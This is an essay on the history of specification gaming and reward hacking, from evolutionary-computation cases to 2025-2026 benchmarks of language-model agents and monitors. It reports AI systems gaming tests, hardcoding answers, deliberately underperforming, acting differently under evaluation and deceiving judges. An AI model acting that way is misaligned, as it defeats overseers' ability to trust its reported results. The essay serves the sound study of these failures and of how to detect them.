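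Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Faster replication would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutation had increased the rate, the system removed the mutant. Replication rates levelled off for a while, as he had expected, and then started to rise again.

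Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement, but they replicated quickly everywhere else. They didn't need to understand that he was testing them, because the system removed fast mutants except those that happened to halt on those inputs.

Ofria first gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and the mutants that passed could then replicate faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that started to replicate faster than its ancestors.

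Clune had a simpler problem of this kind when he, Kai Olav Ellefsen and Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Randomizing the order easily fixed this. In both experiments, the researchers had unknowingly built a regularity into the test.

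### Using evolution to debug the objective

Some researchers had drawn general lessons from such failures in the 1990s. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to stop an aircraft on a runway by controlling the brakes on a cable that the aircraft catches. The fitness function added up penalties for stopping too late and for putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so a perfect score was zero. Feldt warned that the software used to judge the programs had to be free of errors, because it was "a single point of failure" for all of them.

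He had good reason to say so, although he didn't mention it in his 1998 account of the experiment. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, recalled that the evolving programs had revealed a fault in the simulator. If a program returned the value "not a number" at a certain point, the simulator recorded a success that used no energy. Soon every program in the population was doing this. Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing, fixed it, checked the simulator for similar faults and started again.

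In the 2018 collection's slightly different explanation, the programs called for a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero, so the simulator calculated that the aircraft had stopped without any strain. In both versions the simulator mishandled an extreme value, so the lesson is the same. But Feldt contributed to the collection, so even first-hand accounts can differ on the details years later.

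Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed using evolved programs to find problems in a client's requirements before anyone wrote the real software. He examined 400 of his brake controllers. None had exceeded the limit on the force in the cable, which suggested that a cheaper cable might do. Many had put too much force on the aircraft's hook, but mostly at weights and speeds just below the points where the requirements stated a limit. That gave the developers a reason to ask whether the client wanted limits only at those points. Braking light, fast aircraft gently also conflicted with stopping heavy ones in time, so the client might have to decide which mattered more. Feldt acknowledged that this was a small example with a ready-made simulator, and that the difficulties with evolved programs might differ from those with programs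 that people write.

Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) used the same idea in the title of their paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*. As Lehman and colleagues retell the case, the researchers wanted to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They used a standard criterion from geology as their fitness function, and the algorithm soon produced layouts with very high scores. An expert saw in them chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. The criterion had probably worked when geologists applied it to layouts they already found plausible. It didn't include what they knew about plausible layouts, because they had never needed to write that down.

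According to these papers, experts leave some of what they know out of a fitness function, and an algorithm that searches widely will find candidates that show what is missing. Researchers can then correct the function and run the search again. This account is more specific than the observation that measures fail when they become targets, and it came from experiments rather than economics.

Most such lessons stayed unpublished. Feldt quoted Peter Bentley, another researcher in the field, who complained that these bugs "are never reported in any publication" even though they show what evolution can do. He said developers just added another constraint each time. Lehman described a similar habit in 2019, and thought it had led the field to underestimate how common and important reward hacking was. The collection remedied this by giving researchers a place to publish bugs they would otherwise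 have fixed and forgotten.

### What the collection borrowed

Lehman and colleagues cited Campbell and Goodhart in a single sentence, for the general point that pressure to optimize a metric can corrupt it. They used the two laws as an analogy between human society and digital evolution, and didn't distinguish Campbell's claim from Goodhart's. They also borrowed Alfred Korzybski's warning against confusing a map with the territory, and compared evolved solutions to the work of genies and of lawyers who find loopholes. In the closing discussion, they cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and offered their stories to safety researchers as further examples of how hard it is to anticipate what an incentive will encourage. They also suggested that people could develop better intuitions about incentives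 by practising on digital evolution. Krakovna later drew on the collection for her own list.

The first version came out too early to draw on Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. The last preprint is a better test, because by then that paper had been public for more than a year and Garrabrant's post for almost two. Lehman and his colleagues had added several references on AI safety, including work by Krakovna and a 2016 report from MIRI, Garrabrant's institute, but they cited neither Garrabrant nor Manheim.

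An idea can influence a paper that doesn't cite it, as happened with the paper by Kwa and his colleagues, but their forum posts left a trail of that influence and the collection has no similar trail. Its four categories were already in the first version, came from reading the submissions, and don't resemble Garrabrant's variants. Sims's creatures, Feldt's brakes and the GenProg cases are also older than Garrabrant's post.

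When Lehman wanted a classification of safety problems in 2019, he used the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It has five headings: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (how to make good use of accurate but expensive feedback), safe exploration, and robustness to situations that differ from training. Lehman treated reward hacking as one case of a broader difficulty with incentives, and he drew on economics and history to discuss it. He gave Goodhart's law in Strathern's wording, mentioned the principal–agent problem, and described a colonial programme in Hanoi that paid people for rat tails and led them to farm rats.

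None of this theory was necessary for finding the cases. The researchers knew what they had wanted, and in most cases a strange result made them look more closely. Krcah saw scores jump almost tenfold, the GenProg researchers saw many programs with perfect scores, and Ofria saw replication rates climb when they should have stayed flat. They then watched the creatures move or examined the programs. Collecting the stories took a mailing list and people willing to describe their own mistakes. When Lehman and his colleagues wrote up the stories, they took a familiar name for the pattern from Campbell and Goodhart, but every story would make sense without it.

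A theory might have been more useful for repairs. Lehman wrote that researchers usually deal with reward hacking by patching the fitness function, which may lead to a different exploit that also needs a patch. Krcah's second measure and Ofria's second test both failed in this way. Experience helps, but Lehman and colleagues noted that even seasoned researchers get comical results when they first try a new simulation. Krcah or Ofria would have saved some work if either could have used the four variants to predict that the next patch would fail.

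## How reinforcement learning and language-model researchers collected theirs

By 1999, reinforcement learning researchers had a theory for predicting when a common patch, adding extra rewards to help a program learn, would fail. The example of a simulated bicycle shows why they needed this theory.

### A bicycle and a boat

A program that learns by trial and error may never reach a distant goal by luck, so researchers often reward it for progress along the way, a method called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that took it towards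 the goal.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to prevent this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each situation a number, its potential Φ, and sets the extra reward for each move to the change in potential:

extra reward = Φ(after the move) − Φ(before the move)

Suppose the potential is the distance to the goal in metres, with a minus sign. A lap that brings the bicycle 10 metres closer and then takes it 10 metres back earns 10 − 10 = 0. If the bicycle earned a point for each metre of approach and lost nothing on the way back, the same lap would earn 10, and so would every further lap. Ng and his colleagues proved that extra rewards based on a potential never change which behaviour is best, and that any other kind will change it in at least some environments. (If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the first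 term needs the same discount.)

This result gave designers a formal condition, a prediction and a remedy, eighteen years before Garrabrant's post. But it assumes the designer has rewarded the right final outcome, so it covers only part of the problem.

The best-known case from reinforcement learning comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI was training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of learning algorithms on racing games.

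The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues later attributed the boat's behavior to bad reward shaping. The points for targets acted as intermediate rewards but weren't derived from a potential function. If they had been, a boat that returned to the same spot with the same targets standing would have lost the points it had gained since it was last there. But OpenAI had used the game's own score rather than designing these rewards, much as a ministry might use an existing test.

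Whether the boat failed also depends on what OpenAI wanted. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that someone who develops learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given, so finding a loophole is a good sign. The boat had learned to score very well, but it was a failure for anyone who wanted the benchmark to measure racing or who wanted to use the same methods on a real boat.

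OpenAI suggested having programs imitate human players, asking people to rate the programs' behaviour, or training programs on many similar games so that they could infer the usual aim of such games. It warned that a program that had played many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly assume that leaving the road never matters much.

### Six sources of reward hacking

OpenAI's account of the boat race doesn't mention Goodhart's law. It refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei had co-written six months earlier. That paper described six ways in which reward hacking can arise, several of them involving an imaginary cleaning robot:

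- *Partially observed goals*: The robot can't confirm directly that the office is clean, so its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It closes its eyes.
- *Complicated systems*: The more complex a program is and the more strategies it has, the more likely it is that one of them exploits a bug.
- *Abstract rewards*: A neural network may have to judge whether the robot has met an abstract goal, and unusual inputs can fool such networks into giving very high scores.
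- *Goodhart's law*: Under ordinary circumstances, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach. If its reward depends on the bleach it uses, it may pour some down the drain.
- *Feedback loops*: A system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, until the number of clicks says little about which adverts are useful.
- *Environmental embedding*: A sensor or computer has to work out the reward, and a program that can act widely enough may tamper with it.

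*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper for Goodhart's law, although the sentence it quoted is much closer to Strathern's. It cited evolved circuits, including Bird and Layzell's radio, as evidence of the wider problem, and research on ad placement as a source on feedback loops. It described these loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure's correlation with the goal fails because the measure amplifies itself. Safety researchers had therefore begun to divide the law by mechanism a year and a half before Garrabrant did, although self-amplification isn't one of his four variants.

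"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that cases of reward hacking seem to share causes, such as goals that a program can observe only in part, and that researchers could work on those causes rather than just leave each designer to avoid choosing the wrong objective. It suggested capping the reward, which would remove extreme payoffs but wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. It also suggested combining several rewards, as Campbell had recommended for social indicators, though some bad behaviour might raise all of them at once.

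Krakovna gave detailed feedback on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so she had studied its list of causes of reward hacking, which includes Goodhart's law, well before the taxonomy existed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also thanks Jessica Taylor and cites her paper on quantilizers and two of Garrabrant's papers on other subjects. Anything Krakovna's catalogue and Garrabrant's taxonomy have in common may have come from these earlier discussions.

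### Krakovna's master list

By early 2018 several people were keeping their own lists of cases. The writer Gwern Branwen had collected some for an essay on a popular story about a neural network that was supposed to recognize tanks but learned to recognize the weather. Branwen thought the story was probably a legend and offered documented cases to use instead.

That April, Krakovna published a spreadsheet that merged the lists of Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others with cases from Lehman's collection. She said she did this because the examples were scattered across several lists. The spreadsheet started with 30 examples, and by the time she reviewed the project, people had contributed 20 more through a public form. She estimated then that she had spent only about ten hours on it, and said that the people who had found and summarized the cases had done the hard work.

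Krakovna included only cases that met the definition of specification gaming, though she admitted the category was somewhat vague. She wanted clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor or surprising, such as the robot in Lehman's collection that walked on its elbows.

A later copy of the spreadsheet has columns for each case's title, description, picture or video, authors, original source and supplier, with links, but none for the cause of the failure. The supplier column can help trace how errors spread from one collection to another. The entry on Feldt's aircraft brakes credits Lehman's collection and repeats its explanation that large forces overflowed to zero, although Feldt had blamed a different fault in 2002.

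Krakovna used the list mainly to persuade people. When she showed someone a single case, they often replied that the designer could just close that loophole. Fifty cases made it easier to see that this approach wouldn't scale. She wrote that the list helped her convey the difficulty and importance of Goodhart's law. One reader valued having examples that had definitely happened. Another found the cases great fun but so obvious that he or she struggled to see why anyone needed convincing. Krakovna noted that a burst of public attention had brought in new submissions.

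She also used it in research, to clarify the difference between two problems. In *reward gaming*, the designer has chosen the wrong reward function, as in the boat race. In *reward tampering*, the designer has implemented the reward badly or left it where the program can affect it. Her example was the video game Qbert, in which the player hops between platforms. A program found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. Nobody had meant the game to award points for this, so the fault was in the software, not the scoring rules. She knew of no real case in which a program had gained control of the channel that delivered its reward, and thought that would be qualitatively different from exploiting a bug.

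Lehman and his colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between a badly chosen fitness function and a bug in the simulator. Krakovna had read their collection, so hers was not an independent discovery, but both distinctions came from looking at cases and deciding what somebody would have to repair.

When the list appeared on LessWrong, Manheim commented that Garrabrant's work on categorizing Goodhart's law addressed one component of the problem, and that the list looked like a good resource for categorizing it further. He also thought it would help to study how people game systems, since they do it differently from AI. On this view, the catalogue would supply material for the taxonomy.

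### The causes DeepMind gave in 2020

The list had grown to about 60 cases by April 2020, when Krakovna and eight others discussed the cases' possible causes in the DeepMind article that used the story of King Midas to define specification gaming. Besides bad reward shaping, they described several other mistakes a designer can make.

One way to misspecify a reward is to leave something out of the description of the final outcome. In one task, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A better description would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the red block to be lined up with the blue one.

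Relying on human judges can fail because the program can mislead them. People rating a simulated hand credited it with grasping an object when the hand was only hovering between the object and the camera. A reward model trained on human ratings can also generalize badly to new situations.

Programs may also exploit bugs in a simulator. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argued that such cases are relevant outside simulators because the designer has made a false assumption about how the world works. Someone who designs a system to manage real traffic might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

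They reserved the term *reward tampering* for programs that alter the objective itself, such as by changing a stored reward function. In their example, a traffic system might nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, to make the drivers' preferences easier to satisfy. Under this narrower definition, the Qbert bug would probably count as a simulator bug rather than reward tampering.

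These causes are different places where a mistake can enter the specification. The article mentions neither Goodhart's law nor the four variants, although Krakovna and her co-author Ramana Kumar had published their mapping of the variants eight months earlier. They may have wanted to spare a general audience the extra terminology, but they were still able to explain the catalogue's cases without the taxonomy.

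### Safety concerns as a common cause

Krakovna made the master list for AI safety researchers, which is the stronger objection to treating it as practitioners' work. She said so when she published it, and she was a safety researcher herself. By then the field had spent years warning that programs would exploit badly written objectives. Soares and Fallenstein had used the evolved radio to give this warning in 2014, and Krakovna had worked on corrupted rewards in 2017. Without that background, she would have had less reason to merge the lists, and her readers less reason to send her new cases.

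This is no reason to credit the taxonomy with the list, because the same safety concerns were behind both. Those concerns could explain why the post and the list appeared within about three months of each other, even if neither influenced the other. But they explain only part of the catalogue. Randløv and Alstrøm were trying to teach a program to cycle, and most of the stories in Lehman's collection come from people who were studying evolution or repairing software. Safety concerns gave Krakovna a reason to gather existing cases and a definition for choosing which to keep.

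### Searching the records of language models

By 2025 many of the new cases involved *agents*, language models that can run programs and edit files to complete a task. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a laboratory may run thousands of agents, so nobody can rely on a researcher noticing a strange result. The compilers either searched existing records or built tasks whose shortcuts they knew.

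METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) mostly took the first approach. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had in 2025 reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wanted reliable examples for testing *monitors*, AI systems that look for such behaviour in other models' work. It searched its records for suspiciously high scores and words such as "cheating" and "hack", used models to help classify the results, and had people review every case of reward hacking before including it.

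The dataset contains 10,919 records from 21 models, but only 103 records are unprompted cases of what METR called generalized reward hacking. In one, a model that had to speed up a training program submitted the starting model without training a new one. METR also looked for models that deliberately underperformed. It found none, so it told a model to underperform. METR produced 1,505 records of this and similar behaviour, then edited the model's reasoning to remove references to the instruction. These records are useful for testing a monitor, but unlike Sims's falling creatures, they weren't accidents.

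METR warned that the dataset can't show how common reward hacking is, because people chose which records to examine based on suspicious scores. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead covers 8,600 records of real use, partly because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test.

### Building tasks with known shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used the second approach to measure how often models game their tasks. Thirteen models worked through tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution, but its files and scoring also offered shortcuts, as Thaman believed ordinary tests often do. A program flagged runs by comparing each model's actions with a set of rules. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs and agreed with the program on 94% of them.

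Exploit rates ranged from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two DeepSeek models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the gap appeared in all four groups of tasks. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly. The rates for the two Claude models rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%.

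Thaman concluded that models exploit a task when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. This explanation is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of the builder than to any of the taxonomy's four variants, because it depends on how much effort each activity takes.

In Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, the shortcuts were in the data. Seven agents had to build statistical models that scored well on a public test. The researchers also kept a hidden test, on which the shortcuts didn't work. In one task, each outcome was the sum of three parts:

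outcome = what the features predict + a fixed amount for each customer + noise

Each customer in the public test (the paper's term is "entity", which could also mean a device) also appeared four times in the training data, so an agent could average that customer's earlier outcomes instead of learning from the features. The first two parts each accounted for 40% of the variation, and noise accounted for 20%. A model could explain about 75% of the variation in the public test by looking up customers alone, compared with 40% for a model that learned from the features. The lookup gave no advantage in the hidden test, where all the customers were new.

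In another task the labels were coin flips, so no model could beat 50% on new data without cheating. An agent that tries many models and keeps the one with the best public score will still appear to beat 50%. On the smallest public test, which had 20 cases, the best of 100 sets of random guesses gets about 77% right on average.

Two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, a label they applied to any submission that relied on a shortcut, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated customers and 16.3% for the coin flips, where the judges disagreed most. The basic instructions forbade using the test answers directly but didn't forbid looking up a customer. Still, in 59% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

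Telling agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a case in which the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. MIRI also described a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers mentioning creatures such as goblins. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models, which also mentioned creatures excessively. The 2016 list of causes already covered this under "feedback loops".

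### What the new categories sort by

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets, including METR's, into 92,761 rows in a common format, much as Krakovna had combined lists of anecdotes. About 72% of the rows are multiple-choice questions, so the total isn't a count of incidents. The researchers also tested six language models as monitors on about 5,000 written answers and agent records. The best monitor rated a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example about 96% of the time. The four strongest monitors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long agent records than on the rest.

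Each group of compilers drew up its own categories:

| Compiler | Main categories |
|---|---|
| METR | Bypassing constraints, ignoring instructions, hardcoding answers, brute force, giving up early, sabotage |
| Thaman | Using leaked information, tampering, skipping or inventing steps, exploiting the scoring format, tailoring work to visible checks, disrupting the evaluation |
| Prasad and colleagues | Selecting favourable runs, misusing test data, interfering with scoring, evading oversight |
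| Quan and colleagues | Gaming style, flattery, gaming the evaluation, exploiting the environment, tampering with the reward, deception |

Most of these categories describe what the model did or which part of the evaluation it targeted. METR added some of its labels while reading the records, much as Lehman and his colleagues had found their categories by reading submissions. Such categories help people repair tests. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring system, checked intermediate steps and varied the files between runs. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no effect on how often models succeeded.

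None of the three benchmark papers cites the taxonomy. Thaman cites the 2020 DeepMind article for the definition of specification gaming but doesn't cite Goodhart. Prasad and colleagues cite neither Goodhart nor Krakovna. They cite statistical research on the effects of reusing test data for the failure in the coin-flip task. Quan and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who had used all four variants, but only as evidence that models exploit imperfect rewards. METR's explanation of its labels doesn't mention Goodhart or the variants either.

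Missing citations alone don't prove that the taxonomy had no influence. But the compilers' categories don't resemble its four variants, and the compilers give other reasons for them, such as testing monitors or finding weak points in an evaluation.

Researchers who start from Goodhart's law may still sort cases in another way. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the law in Strathern's wording and attribute reward hacking to compressing complicated human aims into simple scores. They divide it into four levels, according to whether a model exploits surface features of its answers, shortcuts in its reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding software and tools.

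## Whether the four variants can sort the catalogued cases

The compilers built their catalogues without the four variants, but the variants might still explain the cases. If so, two people who know the taxonomy should usually give a case the same label, and the label should help someone decide what to do about it.

### Attempts at sorting

Manheim had suggested, in his comment on Krakovna's master list, that the list would help refine the categories. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* later proposed sorting a batch of examples into the taxonomy, both to test it and to look for better categories. The examples would come from Krakovna's list, Wikipedia's article on perverse incentives and a paper on AI systems that learn objectives of their own. It is unclear whether anyone has sorted all of Krakovna's list, but there have been smaller attempts.

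In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong writer applied the variants to an everyday proxy, judging how well people reason by how much they agree with you. Yes-men who fake agreement were clearly adversarial. Power was harder to place, because staff give way to a boss in arguments, and the boss hears more agreement even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The writer filed power under adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. Regressional and extremal were also hard to separate, because overrating someone who shares your training in economics seemed the same kind of mistake as preferring an identical copy of yourself, only much smaller.

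The writer still found the exercise useful. The long list of examples under the causal heading fell into three groups, each based on a mistaken belief, such as that disagreeing with someone means you are bad at reasoning. The variants seem to have helped more with thinking of failures than with classifying them.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network to spot reward hacking in Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of AI agents' attempts at command-line tasks. Many of the agents had prompts that encouraged them to hack. They also assigned four of the dataset's 11 exploit categories to Goodhart variants. They classed hollow implementations and spoofed outputs as extremal, reading the checking program's source to extract the expected answers as adversarial, and loopholes in a task's constraints as causal.

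These labels are hard to defend. An agent that submits a hollow implementation only has to pass a check, so it has no extreme score to reach. Belenky and colleagues called loopholes causal because the agent satisfies the letter of the specification and violates its intent, but that is true of all specification gaming. Their software-testing examples of the extremal and causal variants also describe nearly the same failure. In the extremal example, tests run the code without checking its logic, and in the causal example, tests pass without the work that normally makes code correct. For future work, they proposed giving every record two labels, one for its variant and one for the defect in the checking program that made the hack possible.

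### Krakovna and Kumar's map

The most careful attempt dealt with kinds of problem instead of individual cases. Krakovna and Kumar started from an existing scheme that distinguishes three versions of an objective. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is the objective as stated, and the *revealed specification* is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. They added the *model specification*, which is the best proxy the chosen formal language allows, and the *implementation specification*, which is the code that runs.

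In the boat race, the ideal specification is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The model specification is the best reward function anyone could write for the situations the program can tell apart. The design specification is the game's scoring rules, and the implementation specification is its code. The revealed specification, judging by the boat's behavior, is to knock over as many targets as possible.

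Something can go wrong at each step:

| Step | What goes wrong | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Even the best available proxy doesn't capture the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer states a worse proxy than the best available one | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The code has flaws that let the program tamper with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The program doesn't behave as the running code was meant to make it behave, for instance because it explores unsafely | None (a robustness problem) |

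Krakovna and Kumar placed specification gaming in the second row. Following the racetrack is a local maximum of the boat's score, meaning that small changes to a good race lower the score, but a very different strategy, circling in the lagoon, scores higher. They called this extremal Goodhart through a change in regime, because the boat had left the range of situations for which the designers chose the reward. They put side effects in the same row, as cases of model insufficiency. If a reward takes no account of whether a robot breaks a vase, careful and careless behaviour both earn the maximum.

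In tampering, something other than the goal also affects the reward. In the Rocks & Diamonds test environment, a program is meant to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can change the reward function so that rocks earn a reward too. Its reward then rises without more diamonds arriving, which fits the causal variant well.

Krakovna and Kumar also used the map to connect variants to remedies. For extremal problems, they listed methods that take the proxy less literally, such as quantilization, and for causal problems, methods that remove the program's incentive to interfere with its reward. They hoped that a consistent classification would lead to solutions for whole classes of problems, including ones nobody had seen yet.

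They had doubts about two parts of the map. One was the claim that the model specification divides regressional from extremal failures, since a poor choice of formal language could also produce systematic errors. In the vase example, the type of failure depends on how the robot's description of the world was written, and noise has little to do with it. If the description cannot represent vases, even the best available reward function cannot account for them, and the broken vase is a regressional failure. If the description includes vases but the designer forgot about them, the same broken vase is an extremal failure.

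Their other doubt was about adversarial Goodhart. This variant could occur at any step from the ideal specification to the implementation, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal.

Krakovna later wrote that the concepts she had struggled to match were usually the ones that confused her most, and that writing the post had made them clearer. She still endorsed the mapping, but she had hoped readers would suggest alternatives, and few did. She took the low engagement as a sign that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought. That response isn't much evidence about whether the mapping is correct, but it suggests that few readers felt a need for one.

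### Five cases

To label a case, someone first has to decide whether the failure came from selection or intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant noted that the same mistake about causes can lead to a causal failure if someone intervenes, and to a regressional or extremal failure if someone selects. They counted evolution as selection, but the programs that evolution or training selects then act in their own surroundings, which is intervention. For example, OpenAI's training process selected a way of steering the boat, and the boat then hit the targets.

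The labels in this table are a new reading made for this comparison, and the experimenters didn't use them:

| Case | Best variant | Strongest rival | Where the flaw lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | Extremal | Causal | Objective |
| The boat race | Extremal | Causal | Objective |
| Qbert | Causal | Extremal | Game code |
| GenProg's deleted answers | Causal | Extremal | Evaluator |
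| Ofria's organisms | Adversarial | Causal | Evaluator |

Sims's creatures covered ground by being tall and toppling over instead of walking. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an "ignored additional cause" of the metric. Under selection, they count it as regressional if the extra cause behaves like the expected noise, and as extremal otherwise. Height kept increasing over the generations, unlike noise, so extremal is the better label. But "extremal" is misleading, because a toppling creature isn't especially fast and a good walker could beat it. The causal variant fits more naturally, since height raised the score by a route that bypassed walking. It fails Garrabrant's diagnostic, though, because a causal problem should have gone away if evolution was only sampling creatures.

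The boat is a better example of extremal failure. It scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, so at least some of its points came from something other than racing. But one could also call the case causal, because hitting the targets raised the score without bringing the boat closer to the finish.

Krakovna and Kumar's map labels the Qbert case causal because the program exploited a bug in the implementation. Yet the program's score of millions of points is far more extreme than the boat's. The label also depends on what counts as tampering, and the narrower definition in the 2020 DeepMind article would probably exclude exploiting this bug.

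The case in which GenProg deleted the answer files fits the causal variant best. Once the files were gone, every program got full marks however bad it was, much as if a teacher had changed all the grades. But the programs were selected by an evolutionary search, so the extremal label could also apply. That label is the better fit for another GenProg case, in which a sorting program returned an empty list. Checking that the output is in order works well enough for the programs people normally write, but fails for a program that throws its input away.

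### Whether an adversary needs a goal of its own

Ofria's organisms halted when they received the test inputs and replicated quickly everywhere else. If an AI system did this, most safety researchers would call it deception. Garrabrant's examples of the adversarial variant included an AI that does what people want until it is powerful enough to stop. But the organisms did not know they were being tested, and the other four cases involve systems that were only being scored.

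Published definitions disagree about whether a system trained only to maximize a proxy can be adversarial. Krakovna and Kumar required the agent to have a different goal, which it pursues by exploiting the proxy, so a boat trained only to score points doesn't qualify. Gao and colleagues required the system to manipulate the proxy actively. In Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect, however, the regulator adds the metric to whatever goal the agent already has. If the agent started with no goal, the metric becomes its only goal, and the boat qualifies. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, a company blog post, calls the adversarial variant the core mechanism of Goodhart effects in reinforcement learning.

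The broad reading makes the adversarial label nearly useless here, because it counts every program trained on an imperfect reward as an adversary. It seems better to require a second source of optimization pressure, separate from the researcher's measure. By this standard, only Ofria's case among the five is adversarial. His test removed fast replicators while competition for space favoured them, though no organism intended anything. Sims's creatures were under pressure only from the fitness score.

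This stretches the definition of adversarial misalignment, in which the agent *knows* that the regulator will select by the metric. If we require that knowledge, Ofria's case becomes causal, since halting changed the measured rate of replication without changing the real one. Language models now meet the requirement easily, because they can read the checking program and work out how to pass it. But a model that does this only to get a higher score has no separate goal, so it can count as adversarial if the definition requires knowledge but not if it requires a separate goal.

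Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, avoided part of this problem by removing the adversarial variant from the list of mechanisms, reasoning that an adversary can use any of the others. Fronsdal kept regressional and extremal and split causal in two. In *tampering*, the agent changes the relation between proxy and goal. In *generalization*, something else changes it, such as a move from a simulator to the real world. Each mechanism can then operate naively or adversarially. Fronsdal listed Ofria's organisms under generalization and called them an example of a deceptive agent, so the case gets one label for how the failure happened and another for who caused it. This is clearer than the original list, but Fronsdal left open whether anyone can reliably tell naive failures from adversarial ones.

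### Sorting by where the flaw lies

The alternative is to sort the cases by what someone would have to fix. That might be the stated objective, the code of a game or simulator, the evaluator (a test, reward model or human judge), or the environment of files and tools that a program can reach.

For four of the five cases, the answer is fairly easy. Sims rewarded the wrong movement, OpenAI used a score that didn't reward racing, Qbert had a bug, and Ofria's test always used the same inputs. Each answer suggests where to start: score the creatures after they have settled, reward progress around the course, fix the bug, vary the inputs. (Ofria's first repair wasn't enough, so finding the flaw doesn't guarantee a good fix.)

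GenProg's deleted answers are harder to classify. The evaluator was flawed because it gave full marks for missing answers, but so was the environment, which let candidate programs delete the files. Lehman and colleagues put the case under misspecified fitness functions. Disagreement over which flaw to blame does little harm here, because a developer could have stopped this exploit either by failing any program whose answers were missing or by putting the answers out of reach. Being unsure whether the case is causal or extremal doesn't give the developer a similar choice of good repairs.

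Researchers also disagree about where the flaw lies. When a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, Krakovna and her colleagues blamed human judges who could be fooled. Wang and colleagues list camera-angle tricks as exploits of the environment. But people with either view would probably think of adding a second camera.

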